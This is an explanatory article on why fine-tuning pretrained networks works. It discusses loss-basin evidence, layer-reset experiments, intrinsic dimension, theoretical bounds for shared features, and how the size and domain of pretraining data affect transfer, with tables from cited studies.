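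A theorem in the same paper connects distance to the similarity of the tasks. For a very wide two-layer network, and leaving out small terms, it gives

‖W_Q − W_P‖ ≤ √[(y − ŷ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (y − ŷ)].

Here W_P and W_Q are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and y is the vector of target labels. The vector ŷ contains the labels that the pretrained network would predict for the same inputs, and the matrix H (not the Hessian) measures how similar the inputs are. When the pretrained network predicts the target labels well, y − ŷ is small and the weights barely need to move. The theorem therefore also links a good starting position to having learned something relevant to the target task.

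Pretraining also smooths the start of training. Liu and colleagues found that gradients grew quickly as they passed back through the layers of a randomly initialised ResNet-50 but stayed steady in a pretrained one. This agrees with the Mean Var result, and the difference appeared even though ResNet-50 already includes batch normalisation and other devices for controlling gradients.

*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* shows a similar contrast. It plots the loss along the line from the starting weights to the trained ones, and across a plane containing that line. The region of low loss was much wider around the fine-tuned model than around the same network trained from scratch. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, the path from random weights crossed a ridge of higher loss, but the path from pretrained weights did not. After five epochs of fine-tuning on MRPC, another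 twenty changed BERT's weights and accuracy only slightly.

These pictures suggest, but can't show, that flatness causes the better accuracy. The BERT networks trained from scratch were trained with mostly the same settings as the fine-tuned ones and tended to finish with a higher training loss, so training them better might have led them to a wider region. Apparent flatness also depends on the size of the weights. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged but alters the curvature. Both papers rescale their plots to reduce this problem, but the size of the weights can still affect the Hessian's eigenvalues.

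Modern language models have broad low-loss regions too. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Larger models tolerated more noise, and in a model with half a billion parameters the scores declined gradually rather than collapsing.

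The flat region's edge looks sharp partly because the scoring counts each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead calculated the loss from the model's probabilities, it changed smoothly. They argue that fine-tuning within the flat region should preserve a model's existing abilities. Without a comparison with models trained from scratch on the same narrow task, their work doesn't show that the flat region makes fine-tuning more accurate.

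### What fine-tuning changes

If pretrained features account for most of a fine-tuned model's performance, fine-tuning should leave most of them in place. One way to check is to undo fine-tuning in some of the layers, as *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* did by resetting eight layers at a time to their pretrained weights in fine-tuned 24-layer models.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | First 8 layers reset | Middle 8 reset | Last 8 reset |
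|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.5 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 32.9 |
| RTE (the same question, fewer examples) | 75.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

The first eight layers worked almost as well when reset to their original weights, which agrees with the finding that early image layers are general. Resetting the last eight reduced accuracy on MNLI and RTE to about the level of guessing. This drop overstates how much those layers had to learn, because the output layer had been trained on their fine-tuned outputs and didn't match the outputs they produced after the reset. The frozen layers in the half-ImageNet control failed for a similar reason.

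*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a network pretrained to match photographs with captions. It examines the matrices that determine what information attention moves between parts of an image, and breaks each one into directions ranked by strength. Fine-tuning CLIP on flowers, pets or birds barely changed these directions, but the small difference between the old and new weights aligned with concepts from the target task. Fine-tuning seems to make slight, relevant adjustments to features the network already has.

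But a change can look relevant without affecting the answers. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested this by fine-tuning the last six blocks of CLIP, then either undoing one group of changes and keeping the rest, or keeping that group and undoing the rest. They did this for the changes to the attention matrices just described and for the changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each part of the image separately.

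| Target | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Gain kept with attention changes alone | Points lost without them | Gain kept with feed-forward changes alone | Points lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 to 98.5 | 81% | 0.0 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 47.0 to 97.7 | 87% | 1.0 | 96% | 2.4 |
| Flower species | 78.7 to 99.0 | 55% | 1.5 | 86% | 5.0 |
| Aircraft models | 31.1 to 74.3 | 43% | 6.1 | 68% | 12.7 |

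On the charts, the attention changes alone produced 81% of the gain, yet undoing them did no harm. The two groups of changes overlap, so either can largely replace the other. Similarly, resetting BERT's first eight layers did little harm, but their changes may still have been useful, because later layers may have compensated.

The overlap was smallest on aircraft, the hardest of the four tasks, where the network needed both groups to reach its full accuracy. The choice of weights also mattered, since in every setting the attention changes recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of ten random selections of the same number of changed weights. Changes to the normalisation layers, which mainly rescale signals, recovered none of the accuracy gain by themselves. Fine-tuning therefore did not teach these models the task by adjusting scale, though scale may help a network start training.

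Liao and colleagues trained only the last six blocks, so their results can't show what training the earlier ones would have contributed. Studies of intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable directions sufficient for fine-tuning, also suggest that useful changes can be small.

Fewer of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model may be specific to the new skill than expected. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a language model with a version fine-tuned to reason step by step, and breaks the difference down into thousands of separate features. About 48% of them look like features of an ordinary language model, with no obvious connection to reasoning. Features linked to particular subjects or to language affected accuracy more, relative to their effect on answer length, than the reasoning features did. The method can't distinguish features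 that fine-tuning created from those it adjusted in the original model.

Fine-tuning can, in principle, add features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network that lacks one feature needed for the target task. It proves that fine-tuning can learn the missing feature while leaving the others intact, using a number of examples proportional to the input size. A network trained from scratch has to learn all the features from the target examples, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of features.

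## Why can a large pretrained network learn from so few examples?

A pretrained network can learn from few examples because it already computes most of what the target task needs, so only a small part of the solution is left to learn. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adjusted only 207 numbers to teach RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, to judge whether two news sentences mean the same thing. The model reached 90% of the score that ordinary fine-tuning gives. Theorists have proved for several simplified models that pretraining reduces the number of target examples needed, but none of these proofs covers a network like RoBERTa trained in the ordinary way.

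### Why so many weights look like a problem

Linear regression assumes that the output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². If the d weights are fitted to n examples, and n is much larger than d, the average squared error on new data exceeds the best possible by about σ²d/n. This excess grows with d because each extra weight lets the model fit more of the noise.

The sentence-pair dataset, MRPC, has about 3,700 training examples, or one for every 96,000 weights in RoBERTa-Large. By the regression rule, fine-tuning on it should fail badly.

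The rule is too pessimistic for neural networks even without pretraining. Inception v4 has about 41 million weights, yet it reached 93.9% on Oxford Flowers when trained from scratch on 2,040 images. A useful theory therefore has to explain why fine-tuning needs fewer examples than training from scratch, not just why it works with fewer examples than weights.

### Features that several tasks share

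Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed a model in which every task uses the same few features. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and each of the k features is a weighted sum of them. A task's answer is a weighted sum of the features, plus noise:

y = w · (Bᵀx) + noise.

The matrix B holds the dk numbers that define the features, and all tasks share it. Each task has its own w, which contains only k numbers.

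Training has two stages. The first fits B and the source tasks' weights together, using T source tasks with n₁ examples each. The second freezes B and fits a new w to n₂ target examples, so the theorem is about frozen features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the target, in units of the noise variance, is at most

dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂,

compared with d/n₂ for training from scratch. Each term is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples available to learn them. All n₁T source examples help to find the dk numbers in B, and the target examples only have to determine the k numbers in w.

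Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 10 features, 100 source tasks with 1,000 examples each, and 100 target examples. The two terms are 10,000/100,000 and 10/100, so the error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The formula for training from scratch gives 1,000/100 = 10.

With 100 examples and 1,000 unknowns, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, so the regression formula no longer applies and the error of 10 isn't realistic. Training from scratch would need 5,000 examples to reach an error of 0.2, which is 50 times as many. With 1,000 target examples the multiplier falls to about 9, because adding target data doesn't remove the mistakes in B. The empirical data multiplier for Python also fell as the target dataset grew.

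The estimate of 0.2 is also optimistic. The theorem requires n₁ to be a sufficiently large multiple of d, but here they are equal. It also multiplies the first term by log(κn₁), where κ compares how much the inputs vary in their most and least variable directions. Even with κ at its minimum of 1, this factor is 6.9 and raises the error to 0.79. With 10,000 examples per source task, n₁ is ten times d, which fits the size condition better, and the error is 0.19 with the logarithm included.

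The other conditions on size are easier to meet. The inputs and the source tasks must each number at least twice the features, there must be well more target examples than features, and each source task needs at least roughly as many examples as the target.

The bound is also an average over possible target tasks, so it can be too optimistic for a target that depends mostly on the feature the source tasks estimated least accurately. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) proves a bound that holds for any single target of moderate size, with k² in place of k in the first term. For the same example it gives 1.1, which is still far better than any guarantee for training from scratch with 100 examples, but the advantage is much smaller.

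### Why the source tasks have to differ

All these guarantees require diverse source tasks. If there are ten shared features and every source task ignores the tenth, the source data contain no information about it, and more examples of the same tasks won't add any. Pretraining then gives no benefit on the part of a target task that depends on the tenth feature. This may be why pretraining on colour names alone didn't help Liu and colleagues' network to recognise objects.

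In the linear model, ν is an exact measure of the source tasks' diversity. Each source task's w is a point in k-dimensional space, and ν is small when the points hardly vary along some direction. The 2020 meta-learning paper proves that, for any method, the error in the recovered features can be at least of order 1/√(νN), where N is the total number of source examples, so low diversity makes the features harder to recover whatever method is used.

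With enough diverse tasks, however, a method from the same paper can recover the shared features from a handful of examples per task, too few to learn any one of the tasks. The method pools the inputs from all the tasks, weights each input by the square of its answer, and finds the directions in which the weighted inputs vary most. An input with an unusually large answer probably has a large component along the shared features, whichever task it came from, so the weighted inputs vary most along those features.

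Earlier theory assumed only that tasks were drawn at random from some larger collection. Under this assumption, Maurer and colleagues proved an error bound in 2016 that shrank as 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks, no matter how many examples each task had. This bound was a poor fit for ImageNet pretraining, which uses one dataset with many images. Du and colleagues suggest treating each ImageNet class as a separate yes-or-no task, which gives 1,000 tasks that all use the same photographs. Recognizing dogs requires a different combination of features than recognizing trucks, so it is at least plausible that these tasks are diverse.

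Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the argument to features computed by a deep network. Their bound has the form

(1/ν) · √[(C_H + T·C_F)/(n₁T)] + √[C_F/n₂],

where C_H measures the complexity of the shared layers and C_F that of the task's own final layer. Training from scratch gives √[(C_H + C_F)/n₂], so the target examples have to pay for the shared layers too. The square roots make these guarantees weaker than the linear ones. Halving the error takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

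Most current pretraining uses no labels, so it has no source tasks in this sense. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) proves a comparable result for unlabelled data. It models pretraining as fitting a statistical description of the inputs, for example one that sorts them into overlapping clusters. It shows that pretraining helps when unlabelled examples far outnumber labelled ones and the prediction left to learn is simpler than the whole problem.

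### Training a language model with 207 numbers

The shared-feature bounds depend on k, which no one can simply read off a real network. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured something related, the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, with a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It writes the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, and z is a short list of q numbers that all start at zero. P is a fixed random transformation that turns z into a change to every weight in the network. Training adjusts only the numbers in z, each of which shifts all 355 million weights at once in its own random pattern.

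The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable values, q, that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Storing a full random matrix for q = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured transformation that a computer can apply without storing it. They also used some of the q values to control how strongly each layer changes. Without this control, the intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC was 322 instead of 207.

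| Model | Intrinsic dimension on MRPC (3,700 examples) | Intrinsic dimension on QQP (363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

With 207 trainable parameters, MRPC has about 18 examples for each. These parameters move the network's weights along randomly chosen directions. A few random directions would almost never lead to a good solution if good solutions were rare, so a great many settings near the pretrained weights must solve the task. This fits the evidence that pretrained weights lie close to a broad loss basin. Even fewer parameters would probably be enough if the directions were chosen carefully.

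However, reaching 90% of the full fine-tuning score is easier than it sounds. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answers "equivalent" is right about 67% of the time. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the threshold is 81%, which is about 60% of the way from 67% to 90%. Gaining the last few points may take many more trainable parameters.

Pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from random weights and measured the dimension of six target tasks after every 10,000 steps. It kept falling on all six, although pretraining never used their data. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout. Some of the earliest checkpoints could not learn certain tasks well enough for a measurement, even when every weight was trained.

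Larger models also tended to need fewer adjustable values to learn a new task, even though they have more weights. The comparison used public models that differed in their pretraining as well as their size, so size may not be the only cause. Size might help because a larger model can learn more features during pretraining, so a new task is more likely to need only a small adjustment to them.

### From few dials to a guarantee

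A model with few dials can't memorise many labels, and this leads to a bound on overfitting. If training adjusts q numbers using n examples, then with high probability

test error ≤ training error + O(√(q/n)).

For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207/3,700) is 0.24. Setting q to all 355 million weights gives about 310, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The pretrained weights don't count towards q because they were fixed before anyone looked at the target labels, so the argument fails if those labels were in the pretraining data.

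The O in the formula omits a constant that matters here. The proof counts the models the dials could produce. If each of the 207 numbers takes up 32 bits, there are 2^6,624 possible models, and the standard counting argument allows a gap of 79 percentage points between training and test error. Always answering "equivalent" is wrong only 33% of the time, so this guarantee is useless. Storing each number in 4 bits would reduce the gap to 28 points, if the model still worked. The bound explains why overfitting depends on the number of dials and not on the size of the network, but it doesn't predict accuracy.

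It also applies only to models trained with the dials. Ordinary fine-tuning can move all the weights independently, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that no one had proved it stays within a small set of directions. They report that lower intrinsic dimension is correlated with higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But as pretraining continues, intrinsic dimension falls and these test results improve, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

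Low-rank fine-tuning uses a similar restriction in practice. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix and learns a change to it that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 change has 16,384 adjustable numbers instead of about a million. LoRA usually adjusts far more than 207 numbers in total, and it learns which directions to use, while Aghajanyan and colleagues picked theirs at random. Their result makes LoRA's success less surprising, but it doesn't show that low rank is the best restriction.

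### Why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use all its freedom

When an engineer trains every weight, many different solutions fit a small training set perfectly. The one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Its tendency to favour some solutions over others, even though the training objective doesn't specify a preference, is called implicit bias. Researchers have recently worked out what this bias is when training starts from pretrained weights.

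*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies one of the simplest networks in which the starting point matters. The network has d inputs, only s of which affect the answer. It multiplies input i by uᵢvᵢ, the product of two trainable weights. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and the gradient for vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so a pair that starts near zero barely changes at first. A pair that pretraining has made large can adjust quickly.

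Without noise, and in the limit where the two weights in each pair start out equal in size, training finds the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. The penalty on input i, whose final weight is βᵢ, depends on what pretraining did with it:

- an input that pretraining didn't use costs |βᵢ|;
- an input that pretraining used costs nothing if its weight keeps the same sign, and 2|βᵢ| if the sign flips.

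Fine-tuning can freely change the sizes of the pretrained weights, but adding a new input carries a penalty. This suits a target task that relies on the same inputs as the source task but in different proportions.

The number of examples needed for exact recovery is proportional to

s + f + m·log d,

apart from a small term for the chance of failure. Here m counts the relevant inputs that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f counts the irrelevant ones it included. The log d is the cost of searching through all d inputs for one that matters. With 10,000 inputs, 50 of them relevant, a network that inherits 45 with the right signs needs about 96 examples, ignoring the constant. One that inherits nothing needs about 510. If all 45 had the wrong sign, pretraining would save nothing.

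When the labels contain noise, a perfect fit is bad because the network has learned the noise too. Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning finds all the missing inputs before it adds any new irrelevant one, so training can be stopped between the two. Their proof requires extra examples in proportion to m² + mf, though they suspect a better argument could remove this requirement. Irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining may still survive, because the bias does not push the network to drop them.

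### Learning one missing feature

In that network each feature is an input, so training doesn't have to build any features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* covers the harder case, in which a network has m correct features and has to construct one more. If each feature has d weights, the saving described earlier reduces the number of examples needed from at least on the order of md to on the order of d.

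The proof requires the output layer to learn infinitely faster than the layer that computes the features, and the unit for the missing feature to start with very small weights. Small weights change direction much faster than large ones, so the new unit finds its feature while the old units have hardly moved. The proof also assumes that the features are at right angles to one another and that d is at least a large multiple of m². Otherwise the new unit may start in a region from which training leads it to the wrong answer.

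The paper's own experiment shows how much the learning rates matter. It used 20 inherited features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Learning the one missing feature meant fitting 500 weights, instead of the 10,500 needed to learn all 21 features from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for both layers, fitted the training data almost perfectly but damaged the inherited features and did much worse on new data than fine-tuning with a separate rate for each layer. Training the output layer first and then everything together only delayed the damage. Penalizing changes to the pretrained feature weights worked well, though this task suits that method unusually well because the old features need no changes.

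This gives some support to the common practice of using smaller learning rates for pretrained layers, as Howard and Ruder did in ULMFiT. It also means the theorem doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning succeeds with a single learning rate. Real networks may tolerate a single rate better because they have many spare features or train only briefly, but the theorem doesn't cover either possibility.

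### When the theory favours training from scratch

In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) calculated when pretraining lowers or raises error on the target task. They studied infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse because random differences between units average out. Their most explicit formulas are for linear networks whose pretrained features stay frozen while the network learns the target task.

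Let ν be the number of target examples divided by the number of inputs, with ν below 1, and let α measure how similar the source and target tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. On a scale where always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, training from scratch gives 1 − ν. With unlimited source data, their formula for the pretrained network can be rearranged as

(1 − ν) · [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)],

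where χ grows with how strongly pretraining reshapes the features. With 1,000 inputs, 100 target examples and χ = 10, training from scratch gives a loss of 0.90. Pretraining lowers it to 0.23 if the tasks are identical and to 0.73 if α is 0.5, and leaves it at 0.90 if they are unrelated. In this case pretraining never does harm.

Pretraining can do harm if it reshapes the features too strongly. In the extreme case, the network keeps only the feature that solves the source task. The loss is then 1 − α² regardless of the number of target examples, so training from scratch does better once ν, the number of target examples per input, exceeds α². For a target with α = 0.8 and 1,000 inputs, this happens with more than 640 examples.

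When source data are scarce, the pretrained features also fit chance patterns in the source sample. Even if the source and target tasks are identical, a pretrained network reduced to one feature can do worse than a network trained from scratch when the target has more examples than the source had. In less extreme cases, pretraining tends to help when there are few target examples but can start to hurt when there are many.

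Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks that could change their features on both tasks. They pretrained on 10,000 photographs from two CIFAR-10 categories, then trained on 200 from two others. Pretraining lowered the loss at every setting they tried, and their theory predicted the results well. Pretraining on a linear rule also helped a network learn a quadratic one. But pretraining on a fifth-degree rule did not help with a quadratic one, apparently because the network kept relying on features too intricate for the simpler task.

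### Which assumptions real networks break

The 2026 proofs assume that the numbers in each input are random and independent, and the formulas for infinitely wide networks make a similar assumption. But neighbouring pixels and neighbouring words are strongly related. This could make learning easier, because there are fewer separate things to learn, or harder, because a network can mistake one pixel or word for another that usually appears with it. Declèves and colleagues say their proof doesn't yet handle correlated inputs.

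The shared-feature theorems place weaker conditions on the inputs. The linear version by Du and colleagues allows source and target inputs to differ, as long as the source inputs vary in every direction that the target inputs do. Medical images can easily violate this condition because they look so unlike ImageNet photographs.

These theorems also assume that the source and target tasks use the same features, and that the network can represent them exactly. That fails on aircraft photographs, for example, where fine-tuning had to change the ImageNet features. The theorems don't allow this step, and Tripuraneni and colleagues left it to future work in their paper on the general case.

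The proofs about learning missing features do allow such changes, but they assume the inherited features are exactly right. Real pretrained features are approximate and overlapping, and there is no established way to count how many of them a new task will reuse, so an engineer can't use m or k to decide how many examples to label. Intrinsic dimension can be measured, but only by fine-tuning repeatedly on target examples that are already labelled.

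## Which pretraining data and models transfer best?

Pretraining data that resemble the target task's data usually transfer best. A larger pretraining dataset also helps, but each further gain requires several times as many examples. Detailed labels matter mainly when the target task has fine-grained categories. The similarity measures tested so far don't reliably predict which dataset will work best.

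### Cutting ImageNet down

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested a common assumption at the time, that good features required all of ImageNet. They pretrained copies of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest on reduced versions of the dataset, then fine-tuned each copy to detect objects in PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Pretraining data | Images | Classes | Average precision |
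|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 58.3 |
| About half the images in each class | 500,000 | 1,000 | 57.0 |
| About a tenth of the images in each class | 125,000 | 1,000 | 49.8 |
| An eighth of the classes | 125,000 | 125 | 50.6 |
| All the images, with broader labels | 1.2 million | 127 | 55.5 |
| No classes that PASCAL also contains | about 1 million | 771 | 57.8 |
| No pretraining (from another paper) | none | none | 41.3 |

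Pretraining on half the images gave 92% of the gain from pretraining on the full set, and a tenth gave about half of it. For a fixed number of images, it made little difference whether the set had more classes or more images per class.

Merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones lowered performance by 2.8 points. The network trained on the broad classes could still distinguish many of the finer ones, but its accuracy was about 15% lower than that of a network trained on the finer classes directly. This loss of detail is consistent with the earlier results on cars and aircraft.

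Removing every class shared with PASCAL from the pretraining data lowered the score by only half a point, so that data doesn't need to include the target's categories. The general kind of image mattered more. Pretraining on Places, a collection of scene photographs, gave a score of 53.8.

Unrelated pretraining data could hurt performance. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into living things and mostly inanimate objects, much like the earlier split into natural and man-made classes. When they retrained only the output layer, a network pretrained on both halves did worse on each half than a network trained on that half alone. Training all the layers for a long time reversed this result for objects but not for living things. They tested only one architecture and suggested that deeper networks might make better use of more data.

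### From a million images to billions

Larger networks benefited from more pretraining data. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pretrained a ResNet-101 on Google's JFT-300M dataset. An algorithm had labeled the images using 18,291 categories, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. Pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised AP on COCO from 34.3 to 36.7 and the score on PASCAL VOC from 76.3 to 81.4. The gain on COCO was larger for a 152-layer network than for a 50-layer one.

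When Sun and colleagues pretrained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added about the same number of points.

However, every network made four passes over its subset, so the one with 300 million images also trained 30 times as long as the one with 10 million. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more data and longer training. Training time clearly mattered, because AP with the full dataset rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. In the same series of tests, pretraining on 30 million JFT images for four passes gave an AP of 31.9, while pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million images for 150 passes gave 34.5.

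In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) pretrained networks on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, with hashtags as labels. Pretraining on 940 million of them raised a large network's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.6% to 84.2%. A network with more than four times as many weights reached 85.4%, but enlarging the network made no meaningful difference without the Instagram data.

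The choice of hashtags could be worth as much as billions of extra photographs. Mahajan and colleagues compared about 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes with a broader set of 17,000, training only a linear classifier on frozen features:

- On standard ImageNet, the matched hashtags gave 83.3% with 940 million images. The broad set needed 3.5 billion images to reach 83.6%.
- On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, the broad set was about 7 points better.
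- On bird species, the matched set was better up to about 100 million images, and the broad set was better beyond that.

Sun and colleagues had found that more detailed labels made little difference. With 30 million images, restricting the labels to ImageNet's categories lowered AP on COCO only from 31.9 to 31.2. The two results are compatible, because COCO has 80 everyday categories and telling them apart requires few fine distinctions.

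Wrong labels did surprisingly little damage at this scale. Replacing a quarter of the hashtags with random ones cost about 2 points on ImageNet.

But hashtags were a poor source of pretraining labels for tasks that depend on position. Models scored 65.3 at marking keypoints on human bodies after pretraining on a billion Instagram images, and 67.0 after pretraining on ImageNet. In object detection, pretraining on Instagram helped more when loosely placed boxes counted as correct. Neither hashtags nor ImageNet's labels include locations.

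*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) found that hashtag pretraining was still very competitive when applied to newer networks. In the 2025 DINOv3 comparison, the strongest models had learned from captions or unlabelled images instead. For small Vision Transformers, Yang and colleagues rank the amount of pretraining data above model size and the amount of target data, but their ranking depends on the doubtful formula described earlier.

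### Why target accuracy levels off

Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer performance. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of models in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* and found that target scores improve less and less as source scores rise, so engineers can't rely on the source score alone to choose a model.

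They collected more than 4,800 experiments with networks of 10 million to 10 billion weights, pretrained on JFT-300M or ImageNet-21k. Most of the tests trained a linear classifier on frozen features, using between 1 and 25 examples per class. For the best models at each level of source accuracy, this formula fitted the results:

e_target = k · (e_source)^α + e_IR

Here e_source and e_target are error rates, and k and α are fitted constants. The last term, e_IR, is the target error that would remain if the source error fell to zero. Suppose k is 0.5, α is 1 and e_IR is 0.10. Halving the source error from 60% to 30% cuts the target error from 40% to 25%. Halving the source error again, to 15%, cuts the target error only to 17.5%, and no reduction in source error can bring the target error below 10%.

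The remaining error changed with the source dataset and fell when the classifier had more target examples, so ambiguity in the target images doesn't fully explain it. The ceiling is therefore partly due to the tiny target datasets and would rise with more labels. The exact ceilings are extrapolations, since no model comes near perfect accuracy on JFT-300M, where many of the labels are wrong.

Abnar and colleagues traced the levelling off to the network's later layers by training classifiers on each layer's outputs. For targets similar to the source, such as ImageNet, later layers always gave better features. But for microscope images of bowel tissue, where accuracy levelled off early, the fifth or sixth layer gave the best features and later layers gave worse ones.

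Source accuracy keeps rising after target accuracy has stopped, probably because the early layers learn general features fairly soon. Further gains on the source would then come from later layers learning to separate its particular categories, such as different kinds of vehicle, which doesn't help with tissue samples.

Source and target accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Raising weight decay on the output layer during pretraining above the best value for the source lowered source accuracy but improved accuracy on some targets. Abnar and colleagues argue that the penalty moves information from the output layer, which the engineer later discards, into layers that the target task can use. The best setting differed between targets, so no single pretrained model was best for all of them.

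### General text, domain text or both

In language, a domain is one kind of text, such as biomedical papers or product reviews. An engineer can fine-tune a general model directly, continue its pretraining on domain text first, or pretrain a new model on domain text alone.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, already pretrained on 160 gigabytes of general text, and continued its pretraining with one pass over 11 to 48 gigabytes of text from the target task's domain. They also trained a control version on text from an unrelated domain and another version on only the task's own training text.

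| Task | RoBERTa alone | Right domain | Wrong domain | Task text | Right domain, then task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT (parts of medical abstracts) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC (reasons for citations) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| SciERC (relations in computer science) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
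| HyperPartisan (biased news) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (product reviews) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Average | 81.3 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

Extra training on text from the task's domain raised F1 by 2.8 points on average, while text from the wrong domain lowered it by 1.1, so training on more text of any kind can't explain the gain. The largest changes were on ACL-ARC and HyperPartisan, and they are the least certain because those test sets have only 139 and 65 examples. Without ACL-ARC, the average gain from the right domain is 1.4 points.

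Pretraining on the task's own text provided about 70% of the benefit of pretraining on text from the right domain. The task's text was a tiny fraction of the size of the domain text and needed far less computation, so it is worth trying first.

In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) asked whether general text was needed. They pretrained PubMedBERT from random weights on 21 gigabytes of medical abstracts, then compared it with other models on BLURB, a collection of 13 biomedical datasets.

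| Pretraining text | Vocabulary from | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| General only (BERT) | general text | 76.1 |
| General, then medical (BioBERT) | general text | 80.3 |
| General, then medical | medical text | 80.0 |
| Medical only, half the computation | medical text | 80.2 |
| Medical only (PubMedBERT) | medical text | 81.2 |

A model pretrained from scratch can have its own vocabulary. BERT's general vocabulary splits "naloxone", a common drug name, into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven, so the network has to learn their meanings from fragments. PubMedBERT's vocabulary includes both words as single tokens.

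Gu and colleagues conclude that starting from random weights gives substantial gains over continuing from a general model. The fairest comparison is between the third and last rows, which use the same vocabulary and amount of computation. PubMedBERT leads by 1.1 points, but BLURB gives six kinds of task equal weight, and the whole lead comes from two of them: sentence similarity, with 20 test pairs, and question answering, with 640 test questions. The two models score about the same on the other four. The experiment is good evidence that general text added nothing when medical text was plentiful, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

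Pretraining text on the right subject can still transfer poorly if it is a different type of document from the task's text. ClinicalBERT, which continued BioBERT's pretraining on hospital notes, scored only 77.3 on these tasks, most of which use research abstracts.

### Do domain models still beat general ones?

Training a model on domain data still improves it, but a newer general model can do as well or better. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models scored about 17% and 20% higher than the general models they were built from. Yet Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average score of all the models tested.

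The advantage also depends on whether the model has to answer from memory. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical reviews. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, did better than Gemma when neither had reference material. When both received the relevant studies, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

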